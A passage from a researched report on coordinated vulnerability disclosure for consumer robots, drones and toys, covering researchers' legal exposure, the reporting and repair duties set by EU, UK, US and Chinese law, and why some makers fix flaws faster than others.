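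Of the 23 cases compared earlier, 11 show whether the maker responded to the person who found the flaw. In four of those, the maker did not respond before the flaw became public, and in one, DJI's in 2017, it sent a legal letter. Silence was therefore more common than legal threats in these cases, though a threat that worked would probably have kept the case from being published.

Makers also apply legal pressure through contracts. With an open-ended confidentiality clause like those of SharkNinja and Boston Dynamics, a company can keep researchers quiet without threatening them. According to Pisaniello and colleagues, the researchers Park and Thomas studied mentioned contract terms more often than any other legal risk, and far more often than any hacking law.

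### Hacking and copyright law in the United States

DJI's lawyers cited the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), which forbids accessing a computer without authorisation or exceeding the access one has. The law allows private lawsuits as well as criminal charges, so a company can sue without persuading a prosecutor to act. The Harvard Cyberlaw Clinic (2024) describes its scope as seemingly worldwide. American courts cannot directly enforce it abroad, but the clinic warns that people who live elsewhere may still face trouble if they appear to break it.

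Two changes have reduced the legal risk to researchers. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people do not break the law merely by misusing information they are entitled to see. In 2022, the Justice Department told federal prosecutors for the first time not to charge good-faith security research. Its *Department of Justice Announces New Policy for Charging Cases* limits this protection to researchers who enter the computer solely to test, investigate or correct a flaw, work in a way designed to avoid harm, and use the results mainly to make that kind of device or service safer. Looking for flaws to extort the owner does not qualify. Under the policy, breaking a website's terms of service is not enough for a federal charge.

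The policy binds only federal prosecutors. The law firm WSGR's briefing *DOJ Acknowledges Limits to the CFAA* (2022) points out that researchers may still face civil liability, so a robot maker could sue someone the department would not charge. States also have their own hacking laws. In 2021 Missouri's governor accused newspaper journalist Josh Renaud of breaking one after Renaud found teachers' personal data exposed on a state website. The county prosecutor dropped the case four months later.

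A new administration could also withdraw the policy without asking Congress. The department has moved the announcement to its archive, with a standard warning that archived pages may be outdated. Advocates still called the policy "the model to build on" in 2026, but researchers told Park and Thomas that they doubted that protections based on nonbinding guidance would last.

The other American law that matters to robot researchers is section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA). It forbids bypassing technical locks that control access to copyrighted works, including a robot's firmware. Someone could therefore violate it even by breaking the encryption on a vacuum they own.

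An exemption for good-faith security research has existed since 2015. It covers locks on a device the researcher has lawfully acquired, and those on a maker's server only if the operator gives permission. It does not protect researchers from claims under other laws, including the CFAA.

The Librarian of Congress has to renew the exemption every three years. The latest rule took effect on 28 October 2024, and according to the law firm Finnegan, the Register of Copyrights had recommended renewing every existing exemption for which someone had filed a petition. The U.S. Copyright Office (2026) opened the next round on 9 June. In August, Blaze and Bellovin filed *Petition to Renew a Current Exemption Under 17 U.S.C. § 1201*, which asks for the exemption to continue from October 2027 to October 2030. The two professors helped win it in 2015 and have secured its renewal in each round since, so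 another renewal seems likely. They also write that software makers have threatened researchers and journalists since the last renewal, and that one of the two professors has faced such threats over his work on voting machines.

The exemption does not cover every kind of testing. In 2024 the Copyright Office turned down a separate exemption for "trustworthiness" research on AI systems, according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024). Breaking a digital lock on a talking toy to find out whether strangers can read its conversations is probably covered, but breaking the same lock to study what the toy's AI model tells children may not be. Testing a toy by talking to it, as the consumer group US PIRG did, doesn't involve breaking a lock.

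### The United Kingdom's planned defence

Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes unauthorised access to a computer an offence, with no defence for researchers. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, promised one. In a committee debate in February 2026, the opposition proposed only a review of whether a defence was needed (TheyWorkForYou, *New Clause 18*, 2026). The government announced its own changes in the King's Speech in May.

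The details disappointed researchers. The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one*, citing people briefed on the proposals, reports that the defence would cover only scanning of internet-connected systems. It would apply only to British nationals with a particular professional accreditation, held by about 300 people, or 0.4% of the workforce. They would have to do the work themselves and stop as soon as they identified a flaw.

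That defence would not cover most of the robot research described so far. For example, the researcher tokay0 took a Shark vacuum apart, which is not scanning. The requirement to stop would also make a report less convincing, because companies routinely want proof before they act.

The government's argument for caution is that a broad defence could give criminals legal cover. British industry replies that Germany, France, the Netherlands, Belgium and the United States have less restrictive laws and have reported no difficulty prosecuting criminals. The Home Office says it is still refining the proposal. Computer Weekly reports that the CyberUp Campaign, an industry group, wants a defence based on the public interest instead.

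### What a company's promise covers

A company that offers a safe harbour may declare that it authorises testing under its rules, as well as promising not to sue. This matters because the American and British hacking laws both depend on whether the computer's owner permitted the access.

A company's promise not to take legal action against researchers binds only that company. Prosecutors can still bring a charge, though the company's permission would make it harder to prove. A cloud provider such as Amazon, which hosts SharkNinja's service, has its own terms. The promise also doesn't settle which systems the company's rules cover, which DJI and Finisterre disputed.

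Researchers who depart from a company's disclosure process can also lose its promise not to take legal action. In May 2026, a researcher known as Nightmare Eclipse published several unpatched Windows flaws with working code to exploit them. Microsoft responded with a statement mentioning its Digital Crimes Unit and possible cooperation with the police. After criticism, it clarified that it did not intend to take legal action over legitimate research alone. There is no sign that SharkNinja threatened tokay0 for publishing early.

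Being accepted into a company's bug bounty programme does not rule out a lawsuit. In 2019 Apple sued Corellium, which sells virtual copies of iPhones, although it had accepted Corellium into its private bounty programme. Apple could say it was suing a business over a product. In 2020 a court found that Corellium's copying was fair use but left open whether the company had illegally bypassed Apple's locks.

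### Reaching other customers' devices

Proving that a flaw lets one customer access another's robot is hard without accessing someone else's robot. Careful researchers use two machines of their own, as tokay0 did, or ask the other owner for consent. That is harder for someone who owns only one vacuum or one expensive humanoid.

The Justice Department's policy gives the example of someone who is allowed into one email account and knowingly enters other people's. Sammy Azdoufal's access to strangers' Romo vacuums was much the same. He found the fault by accident, which would help him because the policy is aimed at people who know they are crossing a boundary. By the time he showed a reporter the list of devices, he did know, though he could still have argued he was acting in good faith. No court had to decide the question because DJI paid him.

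In a similar German case, a programmer examining Modern Solution's software for a customer found a database password stored in readable form inside the program. The password gave access to other people's customer data. He reported the flaw with a blogger's help, the company denied it existed, and he published in June 2021, after the company had taken the service offline. Police seized his computers that September. In June 2023 a court rejected the case because the company had failed to protect the password, but in January 2024 he was sentenced to a fine of 3,000 euros. Modern Solution's notice about the breach had called him an "ethical hacker". British industry cites Germany as one of the less restrictive countries.

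A safe harbour clause is weakest when a researcher gains access to a customer's device. A maker can authorise tests of its own servers, but it probably cannot consent on a customer's behalf to a stranger looking through the camera in their living room. The customer could still complain to the police or sue.

Makers can remove much of the problem by supplying test accounts or a second machine, so that nobody needs to touch a stranger's.

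## What do laws require makers to do with a report?

For most of the past ten years, a maker that ignored a researcher's report broke no law written for connected products. China has required makers to tell the government about flaws since 2021, and Britain has required them to provide a public contact for reports since 2024. The European Union began requiring makers to report flaws that attackers are using in September 2026, and from December 2027 it will also require them to repair flaws. None of these laws gives a maker a fixed number of days to finish a repair. The United States has no general rule of this kind.

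### The European Union: reports to the authorities since September 2026

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) covers hardware and software that connect to other devices or networks. It also covers the maker's own cloud services if the product needs them to work, so a fault in a server like SharkNinja's or DJI's counts as a fault in the product. Makers have had to report to the authorities since 11 September 2026, and nearly everything else in the Act applies from 11 December 2027.

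Makers must report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents. *Frequently Asked Questions*, from the EU's cyber-security agency, ENISA, defines a vulnerability as "actively exploited" when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited it without permission. Severe incidents include those that harm a product's ability to protect important data or that put malicious code on it.

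A maker must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of an exploited flaw or a severe incident, and a fuller report within 72 hours. For an exploited flaw, it must send a final report within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available. For a severe incident, the final report is due a month after the 72-hour report. A maker that never releases a fix or workaround for an exploited flaw may therefore never have to send the final report. *Get Ready*, a briefing from the law firm Skadden (Werry, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues, 2026), confirms that the reporting duty does not itself require a fix.

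The maker files each report once, on a platform that ENISA runs. The report goes to ENISA and to the national cyber-security response team of the country where the maker makes most of its security decisions. A company with no base in the EU reports in the country of its authorised EU representative. If it has no representative, it reports in the country of its main importer, or, if it has no importer, its main distributor. If it has none of these, it reports in the country where it has the most users. These rules matter for robots because many of their makers are in China or the United States.

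The maker must also tell affected customers and explain how they can protect themselves. The Act sets no deadline in hours for this, but the national team may warn customers if the maker is slow. Reports to the authorities usually stay confidential.

A researcher's report doesn't trigger any of these duties on its own. Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations*, another law firm's guide, says that even a very serious flaw need not be reported without reliable evidence of exploitation. There is no public evidence that criminals used SharkNinja's 2026 flaw, so the same flaw today would probably require no report. The 2024 Ecovacs hijackings probably would. Ecovacs blamed reused passwords, and a company might argue that this is not a vulnerability in its product, but it would be hard to argue that strangers watching through a vacuum's camera was not a severe incident.

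The reporting deadline starts to run once an initial assessment gives the maker reasonable certainty, and Addleshaw Goddard notes that a customer complaint or a news story can trigger that assessment. Spiral Toys' chief executive said in 2017 that a company doesn't respond to strangers about a data breach. Ignoring them would now be a legal risk. But the rule still favours companies that don't look for problems, because one that keeps poor logs or lets its mailbox fill up will seldom have reliable evidence that anyone exploited a flaw. The 2027 rules should narrow this loophole by requiring products to record relevant activity such as access to data, though users may opt out.

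The Act lets anyone, including researchers, report a flaw voluntarily, but ENISA has not yet built that function into the new platform. The agency tells people who are not manufacturers to write to their national response team.

### Can the EU already fine anyone?

Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a maker that breaks the reporting rules risks a fine of up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Read literally, the Act does not apply its own fines until 11 December 2027, 15 months after reporting became compulsory. Only the reporting article and a chapter on the bodies that assess products take effect earlier, and neither includes the article on fines. Pesce, however, writes in *Cyber Resilience Act Timeline*, a guide from the security firm Finite State, that the reporting duty has been enforceable since September 2026.

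A weakness of the literal reading is that the article creating the reporting platform isn't on the early list either, yet ENISA opened the platform on 11 September. The question will stay open until a national authority tries to fine someone. Either way, the Act exempts small companies from fines for missing the 24-hour deadline.

Amendments have not changed either date. Digital Policy Alert, a legislation tracker, lists a provision on compliance with the Act that came into force on 2 August 2026 as part of changes to the EU's AI rules. A separate proposal, the Digital Omnibus, would let companies report under several EU laws through one channel. It was still before the legislators in September, and Addleshaw Goddard says it would keep the different deadlines.

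### What the EU adds in December 2027

The wider duties are much closer to the practice that CISA recommends. Makers must have and enforce a coordinated disclosure policy, give an address for reports, and name a contact point that does not limit customers to automated tools. An unanswered mailbox, like the ones the CloudPets researchers wrote to, would be hard to reconcile with these rules.

Makers must repair flaws "without delay", provide free security updates and, where feasible, keep those updates separate from new features. Where applicable, devices should install them automatically by default, which would help with the vacuums that missed Ecovacs's firmware fixes. After a repair, the maker must publish a description of the flaw and its severity, the products affected and what owners should do, though it may wait until owners have had a chance to install the update. DJI's vague 2020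 release notes would not meet that standard, and neither would Unitree's silence about which firmware versions are safe.

The European Union also requires makers to support a product for at least five years, unless people are expected to use it for less time. Makers must show buyers the month and year when support ends. Internet-connected toys that talk or film are classed as "important" products, which face stricter checks before sale. The list of these products doesn't name robot vacuums. Pesce explains that a product's core function decides its category, so a vacuum with a camera probably doesn't count as a security camera.

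National market surveillance authorities will enforce these rules. They can order a company to withdraw or recall a product, and may buy products under a false identity to test them. For a company that sells hundreds of thousands of robots in Europe, losing access to that market could cost more than the fine.

Most machines already in people's homes will never come under the wider rules. Each unit placed on the EU market before 11 December 2027 is exempt unless the maker substantially modifies it afterwards, even if later units of the same model are covered. Pesce cites the European Commission's example of a router whose units are exempt if placed on the market in November 2027 but not if placed on it from January 2028. Only the reporting duty applies to the older machines, and it continues after the maker stops supporting them. A company may therefore have to tell the authorities that criminals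 are using a flaw in an old vacuum, and warn its owners, even though this law doesn't require it to fix the flaw.

### The United Kingdom: a contact and a promise

Britain's rules for connected consumer products came into force on 29 April 2024 under the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act. *Regulations*, a page from the Office for Product Safety and Standards, lists three requirements. Makers may not use universal default or easily guessed passwords, must publish how to report a security problem, and must state the minimum period for which they will supply security updates.

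The British reporting rule requires a maker to give at least one contact and to say when a person who reports a flaw can expect an acknowledgement, and then progress updates until the problem is resolved. The maker chooses those times. SharkNinja's policy has the form the rule requires, but the company's repair was still slow.

Companies certify their own compliance. A statement of compliance must accompany the product, but nobody independent has to test it, according to InterTradeIreland's guide for exporters, *Understanding the UK Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act*. Makers must also investigate possible failures to comply. They must keep records of them for at least ten years, according to Chambers' legal reference guide *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026). A failure to comply means a breach of the three rules, such as a missing contact, so an ordinary software flaw is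 not necessarily one.

OPSS can order a company to comply, to stop selling a product or to recall it. Ignoring such an order is a criminal offence. Cooley's *European Tech Regulation* puts the maximum penalty at £10 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, plus up to £20,000 a day if the breach continues. The 4% is a larger share of revenue than the EU can fine a company.

There is little sign that OPSS has used these powers. OPSS says in *Consumer connectable product security regulations* that it will publish details of any enforcement action it takes. But it groups its published actions from October 2025 to March 2026 under construction products and product safety, with no heading for connected devices. It may have listed a connected-device case under product safety, or persuaded companies informally to comply. Still, a maker deciding how seriously to take the rules in their second year would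 have found no prominent example of a company penalised for breaking them.

### The United States: a voluntary label and state laws

The US federal approach was the Cyber Trust Mark, a voluntary label for connected consumer products that meet a security standard. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) adopted the rules in March 2024. Shoppers would scan a code beside the label to see details such as how long the maker would supply updates. The standard calls for makers to be able to receive reports of flaws, so the label would have rewarded companies with a working contact for such reports.

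The label stalled before it reached shops. The FCC chose UL Solutions, a product-testing company, to lead the programme, and later opened an inquiry into the company's ties to China. UL Solutions withdrew in December 2025, and the programme entered 2026 without a lead administrator. Even if revived, the label would not cover the makers with the longest public records. DJI and Unitree may not use it because they are on the FCC's list of security risks, and a maker that ignores researchers can choose not to apply.

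Since 1 January 2020, California has required connected devices to have reasonable security features. A device that people can log in to from outside the local network meets this requirement if each unit has its own password or makes the owner set a new one. The state attorney general and local prosecutors enforce the law, and individuals cannot sue under it. Oregon has had a similar law since the same date. Neither law requires a company to publish a contact for reports, answer a researcher or fix a reported flaw.

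Federal law covers vulnerability reports when the government is the customer. The Internet of Things Cybersecurity Improvement Act of 2020 restricts agencies from buying connected devices that would prevent them from following official guidelines, including those on disclosure. Consumers have to rely on more general laws. The Federal Trade Commission used the children's privacy law against VTech, which paid $650,000 in 2018 after its breach, but such cases come years after the harm.

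### China: two days to tell the ministry

China's rules on vulnerabilities in network products, issued jointly by the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, the internet regulator and the Ministry of Public Security, took effect on 1 September 2021. A maker in China must keep a channel open for reports, check any flaw it learns of, and send the details to the industry ministry's platform within two days. It must then repair the flaw promptly and tell customers if they need to do anything. Penalties come from the country's Cybersecurity Law, amendments to which took effect in January 2026.

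The Chinese rule covers far more flaws than the European one. Europe requires makers to report a flaw once attackers are using it, while China requires a report as soon as the maker knows the flaw exists, which is usually before there is a fix.

The rules also bar other people from publishing a flaw before the maker has a remedy, unless they first consult the maker and the ministries. They also forbid giving unpublished details to foreign organisations or individuals other than the product's maker. A researcher in Shanghai who finds a flaw in a Shark vacuum may therefore tell SharkNinja, but would risk breaking the rules by asking CERT/CC in Pittsburgh for help if SharkNinja didn't answer.

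When a foreign researcher reports a flaw to DJI, Ecovacs or Unitree, the Chinese government may learn of it within days. Unitree took about three months to block the phone-app attack on its Go2 after reproducing it. If the company followed the rules, the ministry had the details for all that time, while owners were still exposed.

It is less certain what happens to such details afterwards. *Sleight of Hand*, a 2023 Atlantic Council report by Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso, traced how reports to the ministry's platform are shared with other bodies, some of them connected to China's intelligence service. Microsoft argued in 2022 that Chinese state hackers' growing use of previously unknown flaws probably reflected the first full year of the rules. Microsoft inferred this from the timing, and its argument concerns flaws in general.

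No public evidence shows that a Chinese agency has used a researcher's report about a robot, drone or toy, or even that a particular maker filed one. Nothing connects the leak of Laflamme's confidential Go2 report to the ministry's platform. It is unclear whether China would try to apply its publishing rules to a foreigner working abroad. Researchers with colleagues or family in China have more reason to worry about that.

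Reporting a flaw to the maker is still better than keeping quiet, because owners remain exposed until the maker knows what to repair. A researcher can also tell a coordinator such as CERT/CC at the same time, so that the Chinese authorities aren't the only ones with early notice.

### Do such laws change what makers do?

The best evidence is Copper Horse's yearly count of disclosure policies. The share of makers with a policy rose 17.4 percentage points from 2018 to 2022. After the researchers enlarged their list in 2023, it rose 16.5 points in about two years, roughly twice as fast. The British rules came into force during that second period, and makers also knew by then that European rules were coming.

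The same survey found that leading makers in British shops were more likely to have disclosure policies than those in American or other European shops. This is consistent with British law having an effect, though the samples are small and shops stock different brands. The gap may also understate the effect, because a company that writes a policy for Britain will normally publish it worldwide.

Some companies added a contact for reasons other than the law, as several did after Consumer Reports' first survey. AgiBot published its disclosure policy a week before the EU's reporting duty began. Given the timing, the law may have prompted the policy, but AgiBot has not said so.

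These changes all affect what companies publish, and there is no evidence that a law has made anyone repair a robot faster. Greenbone's *The September 2026 CRA Deadline* (2026) also cites a survey by the Linux Foundation and the Open Source Security Foundation in which 66% of software producers were unfamiliar with the European Act, a larger share than the year before. Greenbone sells security software and has an interest in alarming its readers, and the survey covered software producers rather than robot makers.

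China offers a clearer case of a government enforcing its rules, though not against a robot maker. In late 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found a severe flaw in Log4j, a widely used open-source program, and reported it to the foreign foundation that maintains it. The industry ministry suspended its information-sharing partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not promptly told the ministry. Other Chinese companies almost certainly understood that the penalty was for failing to inform the state, not for failing to protect customers.

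Better evidence on Europe will take time. ENISA's first report on trends in the notifications is due by September 2028, and the Commission's first review of the whole Act is due by December 2030.

### What the laws leave open

| A maker must | EU | UK | California | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provide a contact for reports | From December 2027 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Say when it will reply | Not specified | Yes, in its own chosen time | No | No |
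| Tell the government about flaws | Within 24 hours, if exploited | No | No | Within two days |
| Repair the flaw | "Without delay", from December 2027 | No deadline | No deadline | Promptly |

The missing repair deadline is partly deliberate, because one limit would not suit both a cloud setting and a humanoid's motor software. But "without delay" leaves a regulator to decide, case by case, whether a repair as slow as SharkNinja's took too long. Technical standards could make the phrase more precise, but as of 2 October 2026 the EU had not formally adopted any that makers could rely on, according to Pesce.

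The laws also leave a gap in how long makers must support a product. Britain makes a company state how long it will provide updates but sets no minimum, so a company can comply by promising very little. The EU requires at least five years for a product like a robot vacuum, but allows less for products with a shorter expected life. That exception may tempt toy makers, who can argue that a child outgrows a talking bear in two years. The bear may then go to a younger sibling or a charity shop, with its microphone still working and nobody fixing its software.

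These laws are hardest to enforce on unbranded imports. The EU will require a name and contact details on the product, its packaging or its accompanying documents, and both Britain and the EU put duties on importers and distributors as well as makers. These rules give a regulator someone to pursue when a European shop sells the device, but they help much less when a family orders an unbranded camera robot directly from a seller abroad, who can close one account and open another. A researcher who finds a flaw in such a device still has nobody to report it to.

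## Why do some makers fix a flaw quickly while others go silent?

No law sets a deadline for fixing a security flaw in a robot, so speed is still largely the maker's choice. The cost of the fix explains more of the difference between makers than anything else on record. Makers that go silent usually have nobody whose job is to answer. A maker's nationality explains very little. Publicity pushes some companies to act, but the evidence for this is weaker than researchers tend to assume.

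### Does publicity speed up repairs?

Economists have studied this question in ordinary software for about twenty years. *The Sound of Silence* (2020), a paper on fixes to open-source programs, cites an estimate that publishing a flaw immediately makes the vendor release a fix 35 days sooner.

Ashish Arora, Rahul Telang and two colleagues studied flaws that the US government's vulnerability database recorded from 2001 to 2003, and published their data. *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response* (2016), a post on the software data blog The Shape of Code, reanalysed that data. In the raw data, published flaws stayed unpatched for longer than flaws that only the vendor knew about. The blog's explanation is that researchers tend to report the most dangerous flaws privately and that vendors fix those first.

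To allow for severity, the blog fitted a model that estimates how likely a vendor is to release a patch on any given day while a flaw is still open. It concluded that privately reported flaws took 35% longer to patch, and a revised model raised this to 63%. The blog appears to have read the result backwards, taking a value above one to mean a slower patch when in this type of model it means a faster one. Severe flaws also have a value above one in the same model, so the blog's reading would imply that vendors patched them more slowly than less severe flaws.

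The result also changes from year to year. The blog's first model implies that vendors patched privately reported flaws of average severity at about 2.8 times the rate of published ones in 2001, 1.4 times in 2002 and 0.7 times in 2003. Only the 2003 figure fits the belief that publicity speeds repairs. The model explains only about 15% of the variation, so it can't settle the question.

The robot, drone and toy cases show a similar pattern. Of the 17 with a usable repair time, seven became public before the fix and took a median of more than 146 days to repair. Another seven stayed private until the fix and took a median of 60 days. Researchers often publish early when a company has ignored them, so this difference doesn't show that publication slows repairs. The four repairs that came within about a week of publication are better evidence that publicity works.

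The prospect of publication may do more to get flaws fixed than publication itself. *The Sound of Silence* also cites a large analysis that found vendors had fixed 80% of flaws since 2008 before disclosure. Vendors that receive reports from Project Zero, and so know the publication date in advance, fix an even higher share before disclosure.

These findings apply only in part to devices. Businesses that buy software often have staff who follow security news and can complain or switch supplier, whereas most vacuum owners never hear of a flaw. Bad publicity also puts less pressure on a company with little left to lose. Spiral Toys had already lost over 99% of its market value when the CloudPets story broke. Even for ordinary software, *CVEs With a CVSS Score Greater Than or Equal to 9* (2026), a study of critical flaws, found that faster disclosure did not necessarily bring faster repairs.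 The average time from reserving a CVE number to publication had fallen to about 33 days in 2024.

Device makers are sometimes at least as good at patching as software companies. *Dataset to Examine the Vulnerability Counts and Patching Behavior* (Rivera Pérez, Hernandez Ganan and van Eeten, 2023) contains patch dates for 2,741 flaws from 104 leading vendors of connected products. Companies that specialise in such products tended to have more flaws than the other vendors but released more of their patches on time. Toy start-ups and young robot firms are probably rare among leading vendors, so the result may not hold for them.

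### What a repair costs

Makers in the robot, drone and toy cases took a median of 14 days to repair a server and about 145 to repair an app or a device. *Vulnerability, Where Art Thou* (2024), a study of the chips in Android phones, describes a similar gap. It cites research in which website owners patched half of the flaws reported through bounties within seven days. The Firefox and Chrome teams took 80 days or less on average, and the chip makers Qualcomm and Samsung took under 90. Chip makers may have to test a patch on hundreds of phone models and have the radio certified again. Robot makers have fewer models to test, but their machines also contain radios that may need recertification.

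Even easy repairs can be slow, because somebody still has to decide to make them. *A Bug Bounty Perspective on the Disclosure of Web Vulnerabilities* (2018) examined cross-site scripting, a common mistake that lets an attacker run their own code in a visitor's browser. Programmers can usually correct it easily, yet site owners took over seven months on average. One possible reason for the gap between seven days and seven months is that some of the owners had invited reports and others had not. SharkNinja, a robot maker, was similarly slow, taking 141 days to change its cloud permissions.

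### Who reads the report

A toy or appliance company may not think of itself as a software company. CERT/CC notes in its guide that more and more makers of traditional products are becoming software vendors. These companies may hire designers and sales staff long before they hire anyone who can judge a report of a security flaw in a server.

A company's size has some effect. In The Shape of Code's model, small vendors released patches at a rate about 19% lower than large ones. The IoT Security Foundation found in its latest survey that smaller makers of connected products still lag far behind on disclosure policies. But the security consultancy cetome describes obstacles to reporting at makers of every size, sector and region in *VDP accessibility and usability in consumer IoT*.

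Small companies can also be quick. Bondu, a start-up, took its console offline ten minutes after its chief executive received the report, while SharkNinja, a far larger company with a formal policy, needed more than four months. It may be enough to have one person who understands a report and has the authority to act on it, which even a small firm can manage.

### Parts and code from suppliers

Makers build much of their firmware from libraries, which are ready-made software that other people wrote. *AutoFirm* (2024) compared the libraries in device firmware with lists of known flaws. About 80% of the flaws it found had been public for at least four years when the maker released the firmware. For the router makers Netgear and Trendnet, the delay was almost 11 years.

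Makers also reuse their own code without checking it for old mistakes. Tay, Nath and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Disclosure is a Two-Way Street*, ran 54 known attacks against emulated copies of 566 routers and cameras from eight brands. At least one attack worked on 312 of them. A flaw in an ASUS router that the company no longer supported was also in a newer model that it still updated. In the two routers' web server programs, 60% of the functions were nearly identical. The team checked a sample of its results by hand and found that about one in five were false alarms, so the totals are somewhat too high.

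Bought-in and reused code explains why makers overlook flaws, but not why they respond slowly to reports. In two of the robot and drone cases, the fault lay in another company's software. Unitree cancelled the key to the Go1's remote-access service within two days, and DJI removed Weibo's code from its app in eight. Removing another company's component is often easier than repairing your own. No supplier is known to have delayed any of the slowest repairs.

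A company may fix a flaw faster when other companies' products have it too. In *Competition and Patching of Security Vulnerabilities*, Nandkumar, Arora and colleagues (2010) studied software flaws that several vendors had in common and found that the other vendors affected how long each company took to patch, even when those vendors sold to different markets. A vacuum maker whose own programmers introduced the flaw has no other affected vendors to influence it.

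### Wyze and the question of nationality

Alias Robotics, a Spanish firm that tested three robots from China and Taiwan, suggested that East Asian makers often ignore foreign researchers. American companies do too, including Wyze, which makes cheap home cameras.

The Romanian security firm Bitdefender found three flaws in Wyze's cameras. One let a stranger log in without the right key, another let an attacker run commands on the camera, and the third exposed recordings on its memory card. Bitdefender's *Vulnerabilities Identified in Wyze Cam IoT Device* dates the first contact to 6 March 2019, when the firm used Wyze's support form to ask for an encryption key, presumably to send its report safely. It tried again nine days later. Wyze first acknowledged the contact on 10 November 2020, 615 days after the first message.

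Meanwhile, Wyze reduced the memory card risk in April 2019, fixed the login flaw that September and closed the command flaw the day before it replied. According to its own timeline, Bitdefender did not send Wyze its technical findings until 12 November 2020, so Wyze must have found the problems itself or learned of them in messages that the timeline omits.

The last repair, for the memory card, came on 29 January 2022, 1,060 days after the first message and 443 days after Wyze received the full details. Bitdefender published two months later. Android Police noted that Bitdefender's 90-day window had closed in June 2019. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, said that most researchers publish after 30 days if a vendor doesn't answer. Schneier (2022), in *Wyze Camera Vulnerability*, repeated that comment and complained that Bitdefender had let Wyze "get away with it". He also wrote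 that Wyze had ignored a vulnerability for three years, which is an overstatement, since Wyze had fixed the login flaw within seven months.

Wyze defended itself in its *Response to 3/29/22 Security Report*, saying that an attacker needed some access to the owner's local network and that the company had agreed with Bitdefender to keep quiet until the repairs were ready. The first version of the camera had too little memory for the repair, so Wyze never fixed it. The company had told owners that security updates were ending but not why. It had last sold that camera in March 2018, about four years before support ended, so the EU's coming five-year minimum would normally have required longer support.

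Wyze also said it had hired engineers to work only on security events, which suggests staffing was part of the problem. Cost explains why Wyze didn't fix the camera, but not why it was silent for 20 months.

The robot and toy cases offer little evidence that nationality explains how quickly makers respond. The median repair time was 60 days in the nine cases involving Chinese makers and about 78 days in the four involving American makers, though four cases are too few for a firm comparison. Two Chinese makers also replied to researchers within a day. Unitree did so in 2025, and DJI did so in 2017 after receiving Kevin Finisterre's full report.

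Studies of other connected products suggest the same. In an early count summarised on an IETF mailing list, 16 of 98 Asian makers (16.3%) had a disclosure policy, as did 23 of 144 in North America (16.0%) and five of 82 in Europe (6.1%). *The IoT Breaches your Household Again* (2024) reports that TP-Link, a brand founded in China, acknowledged the researchers' report and worked with them to test its fixes.

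Local custom may affect how a flaw becomes public. In *1-day, 2 Countries* (2020), Nakajima, Watanabe and colleagues compared three Japanese device makers with three American ones from 2006 to 2017 and found "a stark contrast" in how people disclosed flaws in the two groups' devices.

The country where a company sells its products may influence it more than the country where it is based. In *Missing, Present and Conflicting*, Vetrivel, van Eeten and Gañán checked whether 34,187 product pages in the European market stated how long updates would last. Dutch retailers, which answer to a regulator, gave this information for up to 92% of devices. Amazon's European sites did so for fewer than 1%, and Temu, a Chinese-owned marketplace, for none.

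### Fear of admitting fault

A company that reacts defensively may still fix a flaw quickly, as DJI did in 2017 and 2020. Ecovacs, by contrast, played down its flaws and took months to fix them. Fear of embarrassment or legal trouble is therefore a better explanation for what companies tell their customers than for how fast they fix flaws.

Owners can be misled even when a maker publishes a notice. Tay and colleagues listed 199 pairings of a device with a flaw that public sources had already described, and vendors' own notices covered only 107 (54%). In one case, a researcher reported four versions of a Netgear router as vulnerable. Netgear accepted that one was, but said that two were not and that the fourth did not exist. It fixed the one it had accepted but not the six other affected devices named in its notice, because it no longer supported them.

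D-Link, another router brand, announced a fixed software version for one of its cameras, but the researchers could not find it. Their attack still worked on the latest version available, which left the camera's owners exposed. The researchers concluded that D-Link had either never released the fixed version or mistakenly listed the latest version as fixed.

### Do companies learn from a public failure?

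Several companies behaved better after a public failure, but in each case something else had changed as well.

| Company | Public failure | Later conduct | What else had changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DJI | Legal letter to a researcher, 2017 | Paid a researcher $30,000, 2026 | Published bounty rules; US restrictions on its products |
| Ecovacs | Ignored researchers, 2024 | Fixes for every listed model 56 days after a public notice, 2025 | New EU law on connected products |
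| Unitree | Stopped replying, 2025 | Quick replies from October 2025 and a bounty in 2026 | Planned share sale; new reporting programme |
| Miko | Flaws still open after 312 days, 2018 | Closed exposed files apparently the same day, 2026 | Letters from two US senators |

The new laws may deserve part of the credit. Temizkan, Kumar and colleagues (2012) found in *Patch Release Behaviors of Software Vendors in Response to Vulnerabilities* that software vendors patched faster under legislative pressure. Investors and politicians may have had a similar effect on Unitree and Miko. With only four companies and so many changes at once, nobody can tell how much any of them learned from the failure itself.

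The companies now treat researchers better, but DJI and Unitree have kept making similar security mistakes. A company can hire someone to answer researchers' emails within weeks, but changing how its programmers write and check code takes far longer.

Mozilla's *Wyze Cams* describes Wyze as going from a fairly acceptable company to "quite a questionable one in just a couple of years", and lists the Bitdefender flaws among its reasons for warning buyers.

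### The makers' side

Makers fairly complain that many reports are worthless, and AI has made this much worse. In April 2026 the Internet Bug Bounty, a HackerOne programme that rewards people who find flaws in open-source software, paused its payouts. Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research* quotes HackerOne as saying that the balance between finding flaws and being able to fix them had "substantively shifted". A month earlier, Google had stopped accepting AI-generated submissions to its own open-source programme.

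In October, Google stopped accepting reports of product flaws under its open-source bug bounty after invalid AI-written reports overwhelmed its reviewers, according to *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (Markovic, 2026). TechSpot's *Google pauses bug bounties for open source* (2026) describes the pause as temporary.

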